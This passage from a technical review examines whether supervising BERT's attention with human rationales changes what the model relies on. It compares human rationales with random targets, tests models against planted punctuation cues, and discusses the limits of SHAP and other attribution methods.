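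Eilertsen and colleagues deleted words from the input to supervised models, but chose them by their supervised attention weights. On Portuguese comments, this lowered confidence by 0.45. Deleting the words that LIME selected in an ordinary version of the same model lowered confidence by 0.91. Supervised attention therefore seems a poor guide to the most influential words, but the comparison changes both the model and the method of choosing words. Running LIME on the supervised model too would have separated the effect of the model from that of the selection method.

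No published study appears to have blocked lower-layer attention in a text classifier with supervised attention. Research on swapping tokens is further along, because Herrewijnen and colleagues tested models with and without supervision on punctuation cues they had planted.

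## Random targets and planted cues as tests of reliance

Supporters and critics also disagree about why attention supervision sometimes improves accuracy. Supporters credit the annotators' words, because a model that attends to good evidence should learn to use it. But an attention loss also changes training in ways that could help regardless of which words the target contains. For example, it may make the training texts harder to memorize. Researchers can test these explanations by supervising attention with random words instead. If random words raise accuracy as much as the annotators' words do, the improvement is not evidence that the model relies on the annotators' words.

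### Supervising the wrong words

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, applied this control to a model that answers questions about images. The common answers in their test set differ from those in the training set, so a model that guesses from the question alone does badly. Two existing methods supervised the model's gradients, not its attention weights, to make it more sensitive to the image regions that people considered relevant. This raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% with one method and 49.1% with the other. Random regions gave 48.1% and 49.1%, and regions people considered irrelevant gave 48.0% and 49.2%. A penalty that used no regions and pushed the score of every answer toward zero reached 48.9%. Accuracy on the training questions fell in every case, and Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods worked by weakening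 the model's tendency to give the answers that were common in training.

In the master's thesis *BERT, but Better*, Pieke (2023) trained the attention of BERT text classifiers toward "reversed rationales", meaning every word that annotators had not marked. On film reviews, accuracy averaged over six runs was 82.8% without supervision of attention, 84.6% with human rationales and 86.0% with reversed rationales. On restaurant reviews, the figures were 95.0%, 96.0% and 95.1%. Most of these gaps are no larger than the variation between runs. But in an emotion recognition task, reversed rationales lowered F1 from 0.46 to 0.35, although that score varied a lot between runs.

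Herrewijnen and colleagues ran the most thorough version of this control. They fine-tuned BERT and DeBERTa on full IMDb film reviews, SST, HateXplain, and VAST, a set of comments for or against a topic. For each training text, they randomly drew as many tokens as were marked, using unmarked ones where possible. They supervised the last layer's [CLS] attention weights, averaged over heads. Using attention rollout or three selected heads instead did not significantly change the results.

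They also compared five attention losses: squared error, absolute error, KL divergence, attention mass and order loss. Attention mass is the total weight outside the target words, and order loss penalizes a model for giving a target word less weight than any other word. The table shows F1 for BERT trained on 500 film reviews, averaged over three seeds. Without attention supervision, BERT scored 0.74 on film reviews and 0.53 on Yelp.

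| Attention loss | Film reviews, human | Film reviews, random | Yelp, human | Yelp, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| KL divergence | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Absolute error | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Squared error | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Order loss | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Every supervised model, including those with random targets, beat the unsupervised model. Averaged over the five losses, models supervised with human rationales scored 0.89 on film reviews and 0.76 on Yelp, while those supervised with random tokens scored 0.87 and 0.74. Human rationales had a clear advantage with squared error, but random tokens had a clear advantage with absolute error, so a researcher who tried only one of these losses could have concluded that either type of target was better.

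The size of the gain over no supervision is less certain. The unsupervised model's F1 on film reviews had a standard deviation of 0.16, so one bad run may have lowered its average considerably. Herrewijnen and colleagues also tuned the learning rate separately for each set-up. For 100 SST sentences, the unsupervised BERT ended up with a rate at least 200 times lower than the versions trained toward target words, and a model with such a low rate hardly learns anything. The comparison of human and random targets is safer, because the paper lists only one learning rate and one $\lambda$ for each loss.

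The gains were largest with 100 or 200 training texts. DeBERTa had less to gain, since it already scored 0.94 on film reviews after training on 500 of them without supervision. HateXplain was the one data set on which supervision did not improve results on unfamiliar text. (BERT's printed scores on HateXplain's own test set are identical to its SST scores, apparently by mistake, so they can't be used here.)

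### Supervision as noise

Herrewijnen and colleagues suspected that the attention loss acts as noise that makes overfitting harder. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that the texts no longer predicted them. A model can then lower its training loss only by memorizing each text's label. Without attention supervision, BERT began memorizing after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. With supervision, neither model did, and the loss curves for human and random targets looked similar.

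This shows that an attention loss can slow memorization whether or not its targets are meaningful. It does not establish that slower memorization caused the accuracy gains, or that the effect should be called noise. Human rationales are not random, yet they slowed BERT's memorization about as much as random tokens did. Any second loss that pushes the parameters in a different direction might also slow memorization.

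The noise explanation fits the results across studies. Overfitting is a serious problem with 100 training texts but a minor one with the 550,000 sentence pairs that Stacey and colleagues used, where shuffled targets did not help. In the film reviews, most of the gain seems to have had another source. This may also explain the gains on unfamiliar text that Ferreira and colleagues could not attribute to greater reliance on plausible words.

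Herrewijnen and colleagues also trained models to spread their attention evenly over all tokens, and these did about as well as the unsupervised models. An even spread constrains attention without randomness, so this result could mean that the randomness matters. However, the listed scaling factors for this loss are close to zero, so the loss may have had almost no effect on training.

### Do more informative rationales help more?

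If the gains come from the content of the rationales, better rationales should produce larger gains. Kamp and colleagues tested this using the sufficiency score, the drop in confidence when a model receives only the rationale. They expected supervision to help most on data sets where the drop was small. Across six data sets, BERT's gains had a rank correlation of −0.49 with the score, as predicted, but a correlation this strong could easily arise by chance with so few data sets (p = 0.33). The other three models showed weak correlations or none.

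Four of their tasks show this more simply. In each, the model must decide whether a sentence contains a certain kind of name, such as a person's, and the rationale is the name itself, so it includes all the evidence for a positive answer. Supervision changed BERT's F1 by at most about 1% on these tasks. BERT already scored above 0.9 on three of them, but it scored 0.84 on the fourth and still gained nothing.

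Kamp and colleagues also compared two versions of the HateXplain rationales, one with every word that any annotator had marked and one with only the words that all of them had marked. The broader version helped at least as much as the stricter one in all four models. For ModernBERT, it raised F1 by 22%, compared with 14% for the stricter version.

These results would be expected if much of the benefit had little to do with the content of the rationales. They are also compatible with Kamp and colleagues' conclusion that sufficiency is a poor measure of how informative a rationale is. Kamp and colleagues did not train any models on random targets, which could have helped to distinguish the two explanations. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) also found sufficiency unreliable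 for choosing rationales. Adding about 97,000 rationales to their training data as separate texts raised accuracy from 88.5% to 88.8%, while adding the same number of full pathology reports raised it to 90.3%.

An appendix to the study by Kamp and colleagues comes closer to measuring reliance. Their main analysis covers only unsupervised models, but the appendix adds average sufficiency scores for supervised versions of BERT and Pythia, one of the text-generating models. If supervision had made these models depend mainly on the rationale, the scores should have moved toward zero. Instead they moved further away or became more variable. These averages don't support the strong claim, though they could hide a change in some tasks because they combine tasks where supervision helped with tasks where it didn't.

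### Why change the text

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attribution methods, including SHAP, can do no better than guessing at how a model responds to changes in its input. One property behind the proof is completeness. If $\phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$ and $f(x)$ is the model's output, a complete method satisfies

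$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

where the last term is the average output over a set of comparison inputs. With only one feature, its score has to equal this difference. Suppose that the output is 0.5 for the text in question and 0.5 on average. The feature then scores zero, even if a small change to it would raise the output to 1.

SHAP is complete and also has the second property the proof needs, which concerns models whose features do not interact. The theorem assumes continuous features, and words are discrete, but Bilodeau and colleagues say a similar proof works for discrete features with enough possible values. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP is wrong about any particular classifier. They recommend changing the input many times and recording what the model does.

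Bastings, Ebert and colleagues used a similar approach earlier in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). They inserted artificial tokens that determined the label into some training texts, then tested models on texts where only these tokens predicted the label. Models trained with the tokens got nearly 100% right, and models trained without them got 50%. The researchers therefore knew that the first group relied on the tokens before applying any attribution method.

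They could then check which methods found the tokens. When a single token determined the label in SST sentences, ranking words by gradient length put that token first in 99% of cases for BERT, and LIME did so in 98% at its best setting. Input times gradient put it first in only 29%. Its chance-level score in the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues may therefore reflect a weakness of the method more than what their classifier used. Each of these figures comes from a single trained model.

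Herrewijnen and colleagues applied SHAP to their supervised models and scored how well it agreed with the human rationales. On SST, training with KL divergence on the full data raised the AUC of BERT's attention from 0.49 to 0.83, while SHAP's AUC went from 0.64 to 0.61. Across their experiments, SHAP agreed better with the rationales when the model was more accurate, but not when its attention matched them better. Other attribution methods had given similar results, and the same weakness applies here, since SHAP might have missed a change in what the model relied on. Herrewijnen and colleagues also planted a cue in the training data, so they could look for the change in the predictions themselves.

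### Planted punctuation

One experiment used 500 film reviews, with the punctuation changed in 25%, 50% or 75% of them. In the changed positive reviews, every period and question mark became "!". In the changed negative reviews, every period and exclamation mark became "?". The wording stayed the same, so the sentiment did too, but a model could label the changed reviews from punctuation alone.

Each model was tested on three sets of reviews: some with the same cue, some with the cue reversed, and some unmodified. A model that ignores the cue should do about equally well on all three, while one that follows it whenever it is present should score 1 on the first set and 0 on the second. The table shows F1 for BERT with squared error.

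| Reviews with the cue in training | Supervision | Same cue | Reversed cue | Unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| 25% | Human rationales | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 25% | Random tokens | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 50% | None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| 50% | Human rationales | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| 50% | Random tokens | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 75% | None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
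| 75% | Human rationales | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 75% | Random tokens | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 |

When the cue appeared in 25% of the training reviews, training attention toward human rationales raised the reversed-cue score from 0.07 to 0.27, while training it toward random tokens barely changed the score. Both targets used the same loss and the same number of words, so the difference must come from which words they contained. This counts against the strongest skeptical claim, that attention supervision changes the attention weights but not what the model relies on. Noise can't be the whole explanation for the increase, since random targets add noise too.

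The effect was small, however. The model scored 0.27 on the reversed reviews, where random guessing would score about 0.5, so its predictions still depended more on the punctuation than on the wording in most of them. When 75% of the training reviews contained the cue, human rationales had almost no effect on the reversed-cue score, even though F1 on unmodified reviews rose from 0.55 to 0.83.

These last two results are compatible, as the running example shows. Suppose [CLS] holds the sum of the word's vector and the mark's vector. With the classifier weights (0, 3), "dull !" scores 3 and "dull" scores 0, so the model has no basis for labeling a review without the cue. With the weights (1, 3), "dull" scores −1, and the model correctly labels it negative. But "dull !" still scores 2, so the model labels it positive. The second model has learned to use the wording, but it still relies on the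 "!" whenever it is present. BERT's scores at 75% look like the result of this kind of change.

The other losses mostly favored human rationales as well, by varying amounts. Without supervision, the two scores below were 0.07 and 0.55.

| Attention loss | Reversed cue (25%), human | Reversed cue (25%), random | Unmodified (75%), human | Unmodified (75%), random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
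| KL divergence | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Absolute error | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Squared error | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Order loss | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Only the attention mass and squared error losses clearly reduced reliance on the cue. The improvement on unmodified reviews was more consistent. Four of the five losses improved results more with human rationales than with random tokens, while order loss worked equally well with either.

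Each figure averages only three seeds. The standard deviations for BERT's reversed-cue scores with human rationales are all listed as zero, which is implausible for separate training runs, so it's hard to judge how stable the 0.27 is. Varying $\lambda$ gives better evidence that the effect is real. When half of the training reviews contained the cue, a higher $\lambda$ raised the reversed-cue score if the targets were human rationales.

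DeBERTa relied less on the cue to begin with. With the cue in 25% of the training reviews and absolute error as the loss, its reversed-cue score was 0.51 without supervision, 0.73 with human rationales and 0.52 with random tokens. The scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.26, 0.24 and 0.34. With three runs each, the standard error of the difference between human and random targets is about 0.24, which is larger than the difference itself. Order loss gave 0.71 with human rationales and 0.74 with random tokens, so random targets may sometimes reduce DeBERTa's reliance too. The squared-error scores are identical for both kinds of target at every share of planted reviews, which again looks like a printing mistake.

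Random target regions weakened the image model's habitual answers as much as relevant ones did, but random target tokens hardly weakened BERT's reliance on the planted punctuation, possibly because the punctuation predicts the label perfectly wherever it was planted. A model can learn such a simple rule without memorizing individual texts, so slowing memorization would do little to keep the model from learning it.

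### Whether attention left the cue

Herrewijnen and colleagues kept "!" and "?" out of the random targets. This does not by itself show that the random targets moved BERT's attention away from the punctuation while its reliance on the punctuation stayed the same. If both happened, that would be strong evidence that the cue reached the classifier by a path the supervision did not control.

But they did not measure how much attention the planted punctuation ("!" or "?") received. They scored attention only against the human rationales. With squared error and the cue in 25% of the training reviews, attention's AUC was 0.61 without supervision, 0.69 with supervision from human rationales and 0.54 with supervision from random tokens. The SHAP scores don't measure the credit given to the punctuation either, so SHAP may have given the planted marks less credit in the models that relied on them less.

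There is also a reason to doubt that attention moved very far. The targets for squared error, absolute error and KL divergence came from a softmax over zeros and ones, which leaves a lot of weight on unmarked tokens in a long text. The film reviews average 489 tokens, of which 33 are marked. In such a review, the target weights are

$$\frac{e}{33e + 456} \approx 0.0050 \ \text{(marked)}, \qquad \frac{1}{33e + 456} \approx 0.0018 \ \text{(unmarked)}.$$

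Spreading attention evenly would give every token a weight of 0.0020. A model that matched the target exactly would therefore give each "!" only about 10% less than that, and put 84% of its attention outside the target words. If the review contained 25 planted marks, they would together receive about 4.6% of the weight. The punctuation could then influence the label through the supervised weights alone.

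Attention mass does not have this problem because it penalizes all weight outside the target words, including weight on the planted marks. With random tokens, it gave a reversed-cue score of 0.11, compared with 0.07 for no supervision. This is the closest the experiment comes to showing that a model can keep relying on a cue after its attention has moved elsewhere. But the loss may still have been high at the end of training, and it is impossible to tell whether attention had moved without the weights on the punctuation.

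Only the human rationales had much effect on BERT, possibly because only they direct attention to words that express sentiment. Neither kind of target trains the model to attend to the punctuation, except where an annotator's highlighted phrase happened to include a planted mark. A higher weight on sentiment words sends more of the classification gradient to their vectors, so BERT may have learned more about those words without losing its access to the cue. That would explain why its scores improved so much more on unmodified reviews than on reversed ones.

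Recording the total attention weight on "!" and "?" in the same runs would help test this explanation. If human rationales and random targets reduced that weight by similar amounts, the benefit of human rationales must have come from the words they added. If only human rationales reduced it, the runs with random targets did not test the effect of moving attention away from the cue.
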